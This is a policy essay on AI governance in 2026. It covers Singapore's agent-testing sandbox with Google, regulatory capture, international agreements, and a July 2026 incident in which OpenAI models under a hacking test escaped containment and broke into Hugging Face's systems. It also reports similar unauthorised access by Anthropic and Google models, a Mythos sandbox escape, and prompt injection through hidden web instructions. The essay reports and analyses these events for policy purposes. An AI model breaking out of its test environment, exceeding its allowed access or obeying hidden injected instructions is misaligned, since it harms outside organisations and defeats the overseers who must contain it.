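Regular contact also works alongside licensing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear power plants and also keeps inspectors at each one, where they see the operators daily. Drug companies meet FDA staff throughout a drug's development. Bhatia's proposal would fit easily into a licensing system, although Computer Weekly does not report him calling for one.

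### What Singapore learned from testing Google's agents

In August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies (IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency) opened a sandbox, or controlled trial, for AI agents. They tested computer-use agents, which read screenshots and then click and type as a person would. Google gave the government early access to its own computer-use agent, Project Mariner. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*, Teo said agencies would use it to assess the risks, develop ways to reduce them and share the lessons.

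The trials lasted about four months. Google and the agencies published a white paper about them on 20 May 2026, the first day of the summit. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) summarises the results.

In one trial, an agent checked government websites and found the dead pages, filler text and wrong web addresses that testers had planted. The agent could read a page and notice that it contained nonsense even if it loaded correctly, which ordinary testing software can miss because it follows a fixed script.

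Another agent tested the safety of chatbots before the government put them into use. It could run many tests in various languages and formats, which saved a lot of manual work, but according to the summary it made some errors. The summary doesn't distinguish between wrongly failing a chatbot, which wastes an engineer's time, and wrongly passing one, which lets it give citizens bad advice.

The most sensitive trial involved applications for social assistance. The agent guided applicants or their social workers through complicated forms, which could reduce incomplete applications and helpline calls. A mistake could cost a poor family money it is entitled to, and the agent handles personal data. The summary reports that the agent could do the job, but not how often it made mistakes.

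The main security problem was prompt injection through instructions hidden in web pages and other material the agent reads. The white paper warns that such instructions could lead an agent to run an attacker's code. Its advice on controlled tests and human approval is nearly the same as that in IMDA's agent framework.

The sandbox's clearest results are advice and further meetings, and it is hard to point to a rule that changed because of it. In October 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) and Google ran an exercise on agent security with policymakers and operators of critical infrastructure (CSA, *Press Releases*). That week the agency also held a closed-door discussion with OpenAI and a British government department (Singapore International Cyber Week, *AI Security Roundtable*, 2026).

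The government began adopting other agents before it had the sandbox's findings. The month the sandbox opened, GovTech announced that selected officials would get Agentspace, a Google product for building and managing agents, according to GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI*.

The sandbox wasn't especially fast either, as the white paper came out nine months after the trials began. The officials who took part learned sooner, which is the best argument for this kind of contact. By the time everyone else got the advice, newer agents had already overtaken the ones it was based on.

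### Partners, customers and investors

Google also supplies the Singapore government and is a partner in its economic plans. MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026), published on the same day as the white paper, lists projects in hospitals, laboratories and schools. Teachers from primary schools to junior colleges already have Google's AI tools. The partnership also covers safety, including work by Google DeepMind and IMDA on tests that suit local languages.

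OpenAI's commitment of more than S$300 million, announced the same day, will fund a laboratory that adapts existing models for local organisations rather than creating new ones, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Bets S$300M on Singapore as Its Asian Applied AI Hub* (2026). The work covers public services, finance and healthcare (The Online Citizen's *OpenAI commits over S$300 million to Singapore*, 2026).

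Singapore's economy produces more than S$700 billion a year, and OpenAI's whole commitment, spread over several years, is less than 0.05 percent of that. But an announcement by OpenAI may attract other companies, and a public quarrel with it could put them off.

IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026) announced both deals together with the white paper and the revised agent framework. It rejects a "top-down regulatory approach" and says the government will "co-create" its frameworks with industry. Google contributed to the agent framework and supplied one of its case studies. Google therefore sells the product while also helping to write the guidance, test the technology and report the results.

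CSA's summary says that agents from different companies will need common standards to work together, and gives Google's own Agent2Agent protocol as an example. The protocol is open for others to use and may well be a good choice. But a government agency has recommended its partner's technology in a document they wrote together, and readers can't tell whether anyone compared it with the alternatives.

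### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep competitors out. Capture is therefore a danger for AI licensing as well as for Bhatia's looser arrangement.

Some of the best evidence comes from American banks. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many of the same banks under the same rules, on a schedule that neither the banks nor the examiners choose. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared the two groups' ratings and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. More banks failed where state regulators were more lenient.

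The state examiners seemed to be lenient because they worried more about the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. The study found no sign that hopes of jobs at the banks made them lenient. This is an uncomfortable result for Singapore, because it suggests that honest officials can go easy on companies when they care about local jobs and lack expertise.

The nuclear industry has had the same problem. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted the industry, even though it had joined the treaty that requires the two functions to be separate. After the Fukushima accident, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's operator. IMDA is also both promoter and regulator, and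 it belongs to the ministry that signed the deals with Google and OpenAI.

There is less research on capture in AI. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and nine mentioned their control over information. The interviews record experts' concerns but don't measure how often capture happens. Still, agenda-setting is probably the most likely form of capture in Singapore, because IMDA has few binding AI rules that it could fail to enforce. Any favouritism would mostly take the form of not proposing rules.

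None of this shows that IMDA has gone easy on either company. Bhatia's side can also fairly reply that a government cannot judge technology it has no access to. An official who has watched an agent obey a hidden instruction will ask better questions than one who has only read about it. The US government has also chosen to work with companies. Tanner and colleagues report that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

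Outside experts don't fully solve the problem, because a government that wanted a second opinion would find rather few with no link to the industry. For example, Brookings, where the panellist Elham Tabassi works, lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as unrestricted donors. Brookings says donations do not influence its findings, and there is no reason to think Tabassi's are slanted.

Officials need access, but they don't have to depend on a company's goodwill to get it. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model, whereas Singapore was able to test Project Mariner because Google offered it. A legal right to access would leave officials freer to criticise what they found. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, usually to seven years, in case the inspector grows too close to the people who run it. Singapore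 could set a similar limit at little expense. It could also test rival companies' agents side by side and publish the error rates.

The value of regular contact depends largely on where the threat comes from. Google and CSA have agreed to share intelligence and act together against hackers, according to IT Brief Asia. In *Cyber Public*, Ong (2026), an official at the agency, cited a joint project in which Google's fraud protection blocked 2.9 million malicious apps. Google and the government both want to stop criminals, so they share information easily. But Google may lose money by reporting a danger from its own AI agent, so regular contact is a poor substitute for a duty to report in such cases.

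### Whether companies move to looser rules

Bhatia warns that companies may move to countries with looser rules. Some have done so, although the warning also serves the interests of a company that wants lighter rules.

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The governor suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days later.

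Singapore has lost business to a neighbour in a similar way, though not over AI safety. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land, and many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. The pause shows how quickly investment can leave a small country when another site is an hour's drive away.

The evidence is weaker for environmental rules. Economists have long studied whether factories move to escape them, and a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that the rules do affect where companies build, but that the effect is small compared with other influences on trade and investment.

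AI companies have made threats they didn't carry out. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI later signed the Act's code of practice. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT that spring, OpenAI withdrew the service there, made changes and restored it in about four weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, where California's new safety law applies.

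Companies more often hold back a product than relocate. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Withholding a product can hurt customers and gives regulators a reason to reconsider their rules. But a company can't escape the law by training its models elsewhere, because the AI Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever the developer is based.

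Bhatia's warning is therefore most serious for tests and data centres, which a company can move fairly easily, and for small countries. It is much less convincing for the EU or the United States, because a large developer can hardly give up their customers. Even in Singapore, OpenAI's laboratory exists to serve local organisations, which would still be there if the rules became stricter.

A false threat can still work if officials believe it. Each government may soften its rules because it expects the others to do so. The EU's representative at a United Nations meeting in July warned against such a race to the bottom. The EU postponed its own rules that same summer, but for reasons that included unfinished technical standards, so the delay doesn't prove that it has joined the race. Fear of such a race is still the best reason for common rules. Bhatia, too, told the panel he supported convergence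 on shared standards, though he expected each country to strike its own balance as it competes for investment.

### What scientists from rival countries could agree on

Singapore has had some success in getting American and Chinese researchers to agree. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries, who produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The Consensus, which IMDA staff described in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of them after release.

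The experts met again from 17 to 19 May 2026, just before the summit, to update it (IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, 2026). The new version came out in July. Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang sat on its steering committee. Tabassi, Rebecca Finlay and the panel's moderator, Denise Wong, contributed, as did employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

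*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an update for which Casper and Mindermann (2026) were two of the lead writers, adds society's resilience to AI failures as a fourth area of research, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also gives more attention to open-weight models, which it puts 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and to models that behave differently when they detect a test.

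The document says it is "not a policy document". It explains that countries can share this research with little or no loss of competitive advantage, which is probably why so many rivals could sign up to it. Agreeing that prompt injection should be studied does not require any company to delay a product. Although the group agreed not to write rules, the document also describes limits of research that support having them. It says that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not help enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

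### The divide between the United States and China

Governments had many chances to discuss rules in the summer of 2026. Tanner, Tabassi and colleagues prepared a guide to that summer's summits for a private meeting of experts on 23 July, then summarised the discussion. They describe a widening gap between the two countries that matter most.

China hosted the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, where 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China presents as a way for countries to develop their own AI abilities. No Western country and few African ones signed. Speakers at the private meeting thought the new body was more a symbol than a source of clear commitments.

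The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June, and 35 countries, including the United States, signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Several experts questioned what the group offered its members. After the hold on Fable 5, many members wanted assurance that they would keep access to American models.

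All 193 UN member states could meet in a more neutral setting at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments' top priority was help with building their AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. This split may be as great an obstacle as the rivalry between the two powers. A country with hardly any AI has little reason to put diplomatic effort into restraining frontier developers unless the agreement also gives it access to computers and training.

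A UN scientific panel told the meeting that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Common rules that neither country accepted would cover about a tenth of that power. Rules that only the United States accepted would cover most of it, but American companies would complain, with some justification, that their Chinese rivals did not have to follow them.

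The experts at the private meeting doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as incidents involving open-weight models or risks to the financial system. They spoke anonymously and there is no count of how many held each view, so this is only informed opinion. One hopeful sign they noticed was that Chinese AI law uses the same broad categories of risk as the international scientific reports, which gives the two governments at least some shared vocabulary.

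### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies among the signers. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists those six countries plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It names nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Sakana AI, which Stanciuc included.

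The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google's absence is awkward for Bhatia, who had called for shared standards six months earlier. The company may have had good reasons, such as objections to the wording, but it had signed Trump's accord only six weeks before.

Signers of the Paris Call agree to publish their safety test results, except for sensitive findings, in a standard format and in a shared public collection. This would help with Finlay's complaint that nobody can compare the evidence. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

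Other promises are much looser. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers recognise the value of better arrangements for sharing news of serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds nothing in a country without such standards.

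The French safety group CeSIA rightly said the declaration lacks teeth, because it sets no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk. But the companies' signatures may matter more than the countries'. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models in the world, mostly on American computers, so their promises cover a large part of the industry that the nine governments cannot reach. Anyone will be able to check whether the test results are published.

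Britain plans to take the subject to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Because the United States and China are both members, the G20 is a better place to seek binding rules, though agreement is also harder to reach there.

### A global framework within a year

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, two weeks after the Paris meeting, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to go further and, within a year, develop a worldwide framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that they begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing system and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*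 (2026).

Guterres agrees with Bhatia about the problem. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that the ability to govern AI must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself". As a solution, he wants outsiders to evaluate powerful systems, whereas Bhatia wants officials and companies to keep talking.

The deadline looks unrealistic, since the treaty on regulating nuclear plants took eight years after Chernobyl. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so somebody else will have to pursue the idea. The UN's Global Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but it has no mandate to meet after that. Most of the requests in the Barbados summit's closing document are for investment in poorer countries' AI capacity, which was also the governments' first priority in Geneva.

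A narrower agreement could come sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the convention on reporting nuclear accidents that followed within months of Chernobyl. They had also cooperated earlier without a disaster, agreeing to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. They remained enemies and did not have to agree on how either should run its own forces.

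Guterres asked in Barbados for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A direct line for AI emergencies between Washington and Beijing would be a practical start. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and began copying itself onto Chinese computers, Chinese officials would need to know quickly that it was an accident, not an attack. But the American government can only pass on what it knows, and no federal law specifically requires frontier developers to tell it when they lose control of a model.

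## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and how governments responded

In July 2026, seven weeks after the Singapore panel, OpenAI models in a test of hacking ability reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose website hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. The break-in did limited harm but exposed a real danger, so it is a fair test of the forecast, which Russell attributed to an unnamed chief executive, that governments will not act until there has been a disaster. By early December governments had responded with bills, voluntary agreements and many questions, but the only binding rules they had used predated the break-in.

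### Dates and damage

Saunders reports in *AIPolitics 25* that the intrusion lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, citing dates that a co-founder of Hugging Face gave to Reuters. Hugging Face detected the break-in, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's security alert to 19 July. Staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, said on a Lawfare podcast that OpenAI basically knew nothing until Hugging Face contacted it. Even if OpenAI's account is right, its alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

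The models took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for Hugging Face's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) also found that the models had used four accounts on other online services, but said its own customers' data was unaffected. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The damage stayed small partly because Hugging Face stopped the attack and partly because the models were only looking for the answers to their test.

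Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, and in August it found a fourth case. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test, according to the journalist Joana Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

### Whether it was a warning shot

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the Associated Press that people should take the break-in as a warning shot and stop making models smarter. ABC News reported that he thought stopping would probably require global collaboration. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if a developer could not contain this one.

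OpenAI itself adopted the phrase "warning shot" in August. It argued that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed, and that other developers' models, including open ones, will soon be able to do the same. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. The day before it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI announced that it had shut down a different model after an escape.

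Other experts were calmer. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that people have dealt with cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that help a model attack also help it defend. He added that OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, which investors take to mean that the models are powerful.

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, developed that suspicion into an argument about regulation in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, written for the legal website Lawfare eight days after OpenAI's disclosure. Klonick (2026) accepts that the break-in was real but thinks self-serving hype is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

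Klonick describes three early reactions. Optimists, including Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, admired the models. Delangue found it "quite mind-blowing" that they had done all this by themselves. People who worry about human extinction agreed that the models were very capable and found that frightening. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI's staff, who had lowered the models' safeguards for the test and then failed to contain them. Klonick's own view is closest to that of the security specialists.

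Klonick is most interested in how OpenAI told the story. Its announcement described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out, which made a containment failure sound like proof of a brilliant product. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It even enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives security teams access to its models. Klonick uses the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's grandest claims and so helps to advertise them. She does not suggest that OpenAI staged the break-in.

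She worries that lawmakers who believe the machine was too powerful will turn to an off switch. That would not fix what went wrong in July. A company had disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed a third party to harm, with no outside oversight, no duty to disclose its tests beforehand and no clear liability. She also thinks the government already has a kind of off switch, because it used export controls in June to force Anthropic's models off the market. A bad rule can also be very hard to replace. Her example is the regime behind website cookie notices, which survives although people know it does little.

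Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal tests. Believing that AI companies cut corners like other firms is reason enough to support these measures, even for someone who doubts that models are about to go rogue.

She is right about the switch, at least in this incident. OpenAI could stop its models at any time, but for the eight days before the alert it didn't know it needed to. It began stopping them on the day of the alert.

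Her conclusion that somebody "left the door open" is less convincing. OpenAI says it gave the models no direct internet access and that they got around the barrier on their own. The barrier may still have been poor. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited high-risk systems, told Booth that the test environment was not truly sealed off. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect high-risk systems from the internet.

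The incident can't be dismissed as hype either. Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help, and two rival developers have since admitted to something similar. Such an admission may also lead to a European investigation, which makes it a risky way to seek publicity. OpenAI's longer account in August was much less flattering to the company, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

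In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the incident a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, but says its implications reach well beyond one model or company. That balance seems about right. After Chernobyl, blaming the operators protected the people who had designed the reactor. Klonick fears that blaming the machine will now protect the people who ran the test. The IAEA's advisers eventually blamed both the reactor and its crew, and it is probably right to blame both the machine and the people who ran the test here too.

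### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

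Under a bipartisan bill, a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Klonick reports that the bill covers companies with $500 million in AI revenue and models trained with at least $100 million of computing. For the smallest company covered, 25 days of the maximum $20 million fine would equal a year's AI revenue. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents count.

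The bill would also make companies report safety incidents, which is the first item on Klonick's list. In a case like July's, that duty would be more useful than the switch, which is meant for emergencies in which a company refuses to stop a dangerous model or has never built a way to stop it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of several safety groups that praised the bill, said no law guarantees that companies can shut their systems down.

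The bill has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Members of Congress took up other proposals in the autumn, including the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and the Ban Superintelligence Act. President Trump preferred the voluntary accord that he and several AI companies signed in September. In June, his administration had forced Fable 5 off the market because of a way around its safeguards that was not known to have hurt anyone. It is not publicly known to have taken comparable action against OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Officials may worry more about people misusing a model than about a model acting by itself. Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

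### The European Commission's questions

The break-in came just before 2 August, when the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Lawmakers had set that date two years earlier. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

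On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission would probably have sent similar requests anyway, since regulators with new powers normally begin by asking questions, but the escapes gave it something specific to ask about. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

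In September, political responses came faster than legal ones. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models on the 16th (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026), four days after Dario Amodei had asked companies to slow down. Virkkunen cited the summer's escapes as a reason to seek an international agreement. The EU also backed a plan by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

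By mid-October, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their break-ins after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg dates these requests to October, so they seem to have been a second round. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had hit any EU-based organisations.

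On 16 November, the office briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement work and recent AI incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Paris Call and the UN Secretary-General's appeal came in the same month, but neither was binding.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Even if the investigations open on time, a fine could take a long time. The AI Office is also small, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

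### Whether the AI Act covers an internal test

The Commission may not have the power to punish the companies for the break-ins. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the model goes on the market. Several legal experts argue that this exemption covers the incidents, because both companies' models were being tested when they broke into other organisations. OpenAI appears to have a good case for the exemption, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never planned to release.

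The Commission could reply in several ways. People familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, since it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI can argue that it never meant to test anything on Hugging Face.

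GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, is a better target for the Commission. It was not a prototype, and OpenAI found that it had copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. The Commission could argue that a developer's duties towards a model on the market still apply while its staff test it. The companies might answer that the July incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines.

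Nobody can be confident how a court would rule. The exemption is reasonable, because researchers could hardly work if every experiment had to meet product standards. But legislators wrote it before a model in a laboratory experiment could attack outsiders. If the exemption covers July's break-in, a European developer's most dangerous models may face the fewest rules when they are least predictable.

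### What governments proposed, adopted and enforced

Most of the activity since July has not changed what a developer must do.

| Response | Status in early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July | None yet |
| Senate bill to block unsafe models | Draft from September | None yet |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Proposal | None yet |
| White House accord with AI companies | Signed in September | Voluntary |
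| Finnish and Norwegian plan for a monitoring body | Proposal backed by 22 countries | None yet |
| Paris Call | Signed in November | Voluntary |
| EU requests for information | Sent from August | Binding under the AI Act |
| Formal EU investigations | Reported plan | Would be binding under the AI Act |

Only the EU's requests had legal force, under a law it adopted in 2024. OpenAI seems to have imposed the strictest immediate restraint on itself, by locking away the research model and delaying some of its training.

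Legislators had adopted several rules before July without any AI disaster, including safety laws in California and New York, and the Illinois law signed that month followed California's pattern. This counts against a strong version of the executive's forecast. But Booth reports that California and New York require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so neither law would have compelled OpenAI to reveal the break-in.

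Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's law, says the version that the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. He blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version that the governor signed. New York passed its law without waiting for a disaster, but the signed version hardly applies until something close to a disaster has happened.

### When a shock changes policy

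Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that such an event rarely changes policy by itself. A workable proposal also has to be ready, and politicians have to want it. These conditions seldom last long. Lieu and Moran can hardly have drafted their whole bill in two days, so it was probably the kind of ready proposal Kingdon described.

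Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He found that events have more effect when an organised group is prepared to use them. Scientists and engineers pressed for safer buildings after each earthquake, but few advocates did the same after hurricanes. An event also attracts more attention if it is sudden and rare, if the public hears of it as soon as officials do, and if the harm falls on an identifiable place or group.

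Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for some 14 years when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Television showed dying seabirds, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the spill. At that pace, a law prompted by the Hugging Face break-in would pass in December 2027, so five months without one is only weak evidence that governments will never act.

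The break-in had some of the features Birkland describes. It was sudden and new, and organised safety groups were ready to use it. But it caused no visible harm comparable to dying seabirds, and Hugging Face did not respond with public anger. Delangue instead praised OpenAI's cooperation in a statement carried by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Klonick notes that neither company called for regulation.

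Near misses can make people more careless. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager much as they would have after an ordinary success. People who knew about earlier near misses also made riskier choices. In a 2012 study with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people become more careful when they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, but less careful when they see it as a disaster avoided.

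The July break-in could be described either way. Hugging Face's defences worked and little was lost, but the same models might have attacked a hospital. Much of the dispute over the term "warning shot" is about which description the public will remember. The experiments tested individuals, though, so their results may not apply to legislatures, which also have to consider elections.

Elections probably make the problem worse. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. A politician who prevented an AI accident could expect just as little credit, because voters would never see the accident that was prevented.

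Earlier AI incidents fit this research fairly well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used its model Claude in a largely automated spying campaign. In *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, digitalspirits writes that almost everyone had forgotten the campaign by the new year, and suggests two excuses: people were still guiding Claude, and the public could not see the damage. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a version of Mythos had got out of its test environment. A researcher found out from an email the model sent while he was having lunch in a park. The escape needed no human guidance, but it too drew little reaction from politicians.

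The July break-in had a named outside victim, Hugging Face, and incidents involving Anthropic and Google soon added more victims. Kingdon thought a series of similar events is more persuasive than a single one, which people can dismiss as a fluke. This may be why attention lasted into the autumn.

### The mood in Singapore in October

Two business conferences met in Singapore on 7 October, and Reuters' *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026) found investors and officials much more anxious than the optimists who had attended the summit in May. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said "Loss of control is a real threat" and added that anyone who claims absolute control over an AI agent doesn't know what they are talking about. Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, founder of the Indian drug company Biocon, feared that people would use AI to design viruses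 and said she did not think self-governance would work.

Rohit Sipahimalani, the chief investment officer of Singapore's state investor Temasek, said there could be trouble if safety problems, regulation or disappointing returns made investors lose faith in AI. Russell had made a similar argument to a business audience in Singapore in May.

The break-in does not fully explain this change. The heads of the leading American laboratories had called for a slowdown the month before, and Reuters had reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Many speakers were also worried about a financial bubble. Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, thought rising interest rates would burst it.

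### Which of the Singapore proposals would have applied

Russell's rule, at least as he put it to the panel, would not have covered the break-in, because it applies before a release and OpenAI had no plans to release the research model. The rule might even lead to more such incidents. To prove that a model cannot carry out a serious attack, developers would have to test how well it attacks, often with its safeguards lowered. The regulator would therefore have to set conditions for the tests as well. Nuclear regulators similarly require approval before a company builds a reactor, and the permits in the Ban Superintelligence Act would also cover development.

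Two of Zhang's three measures, labels and a register of agents, would have done almost nothing to stop the break-in. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents were involved until 21 July, and a register would probably not have helped it find out sooner.

Russell's limit on self-replication would apply both inside and outside a laboratory, because it restricts what a system does regardless of who uses it. The harm in July came from hacking, which that limit doesn't address, though his 2023 list of red lines did include breaking into other people's computers. His penalty of withdrawal from the market would have little effect on a model that was never on the market, but a fine of 10 percent of revenue would still be a serious penalty.

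The monitoring after release that Tabassi wanted would have come too late, though she also wanted governance from the design stage, which includes testing. Incident reports could cover internal tests if the law required it. The regular contact between companies and officials that Bhatia proposed could cover them without a new law, since companies can share information voluntarily, but they could also leave things out.

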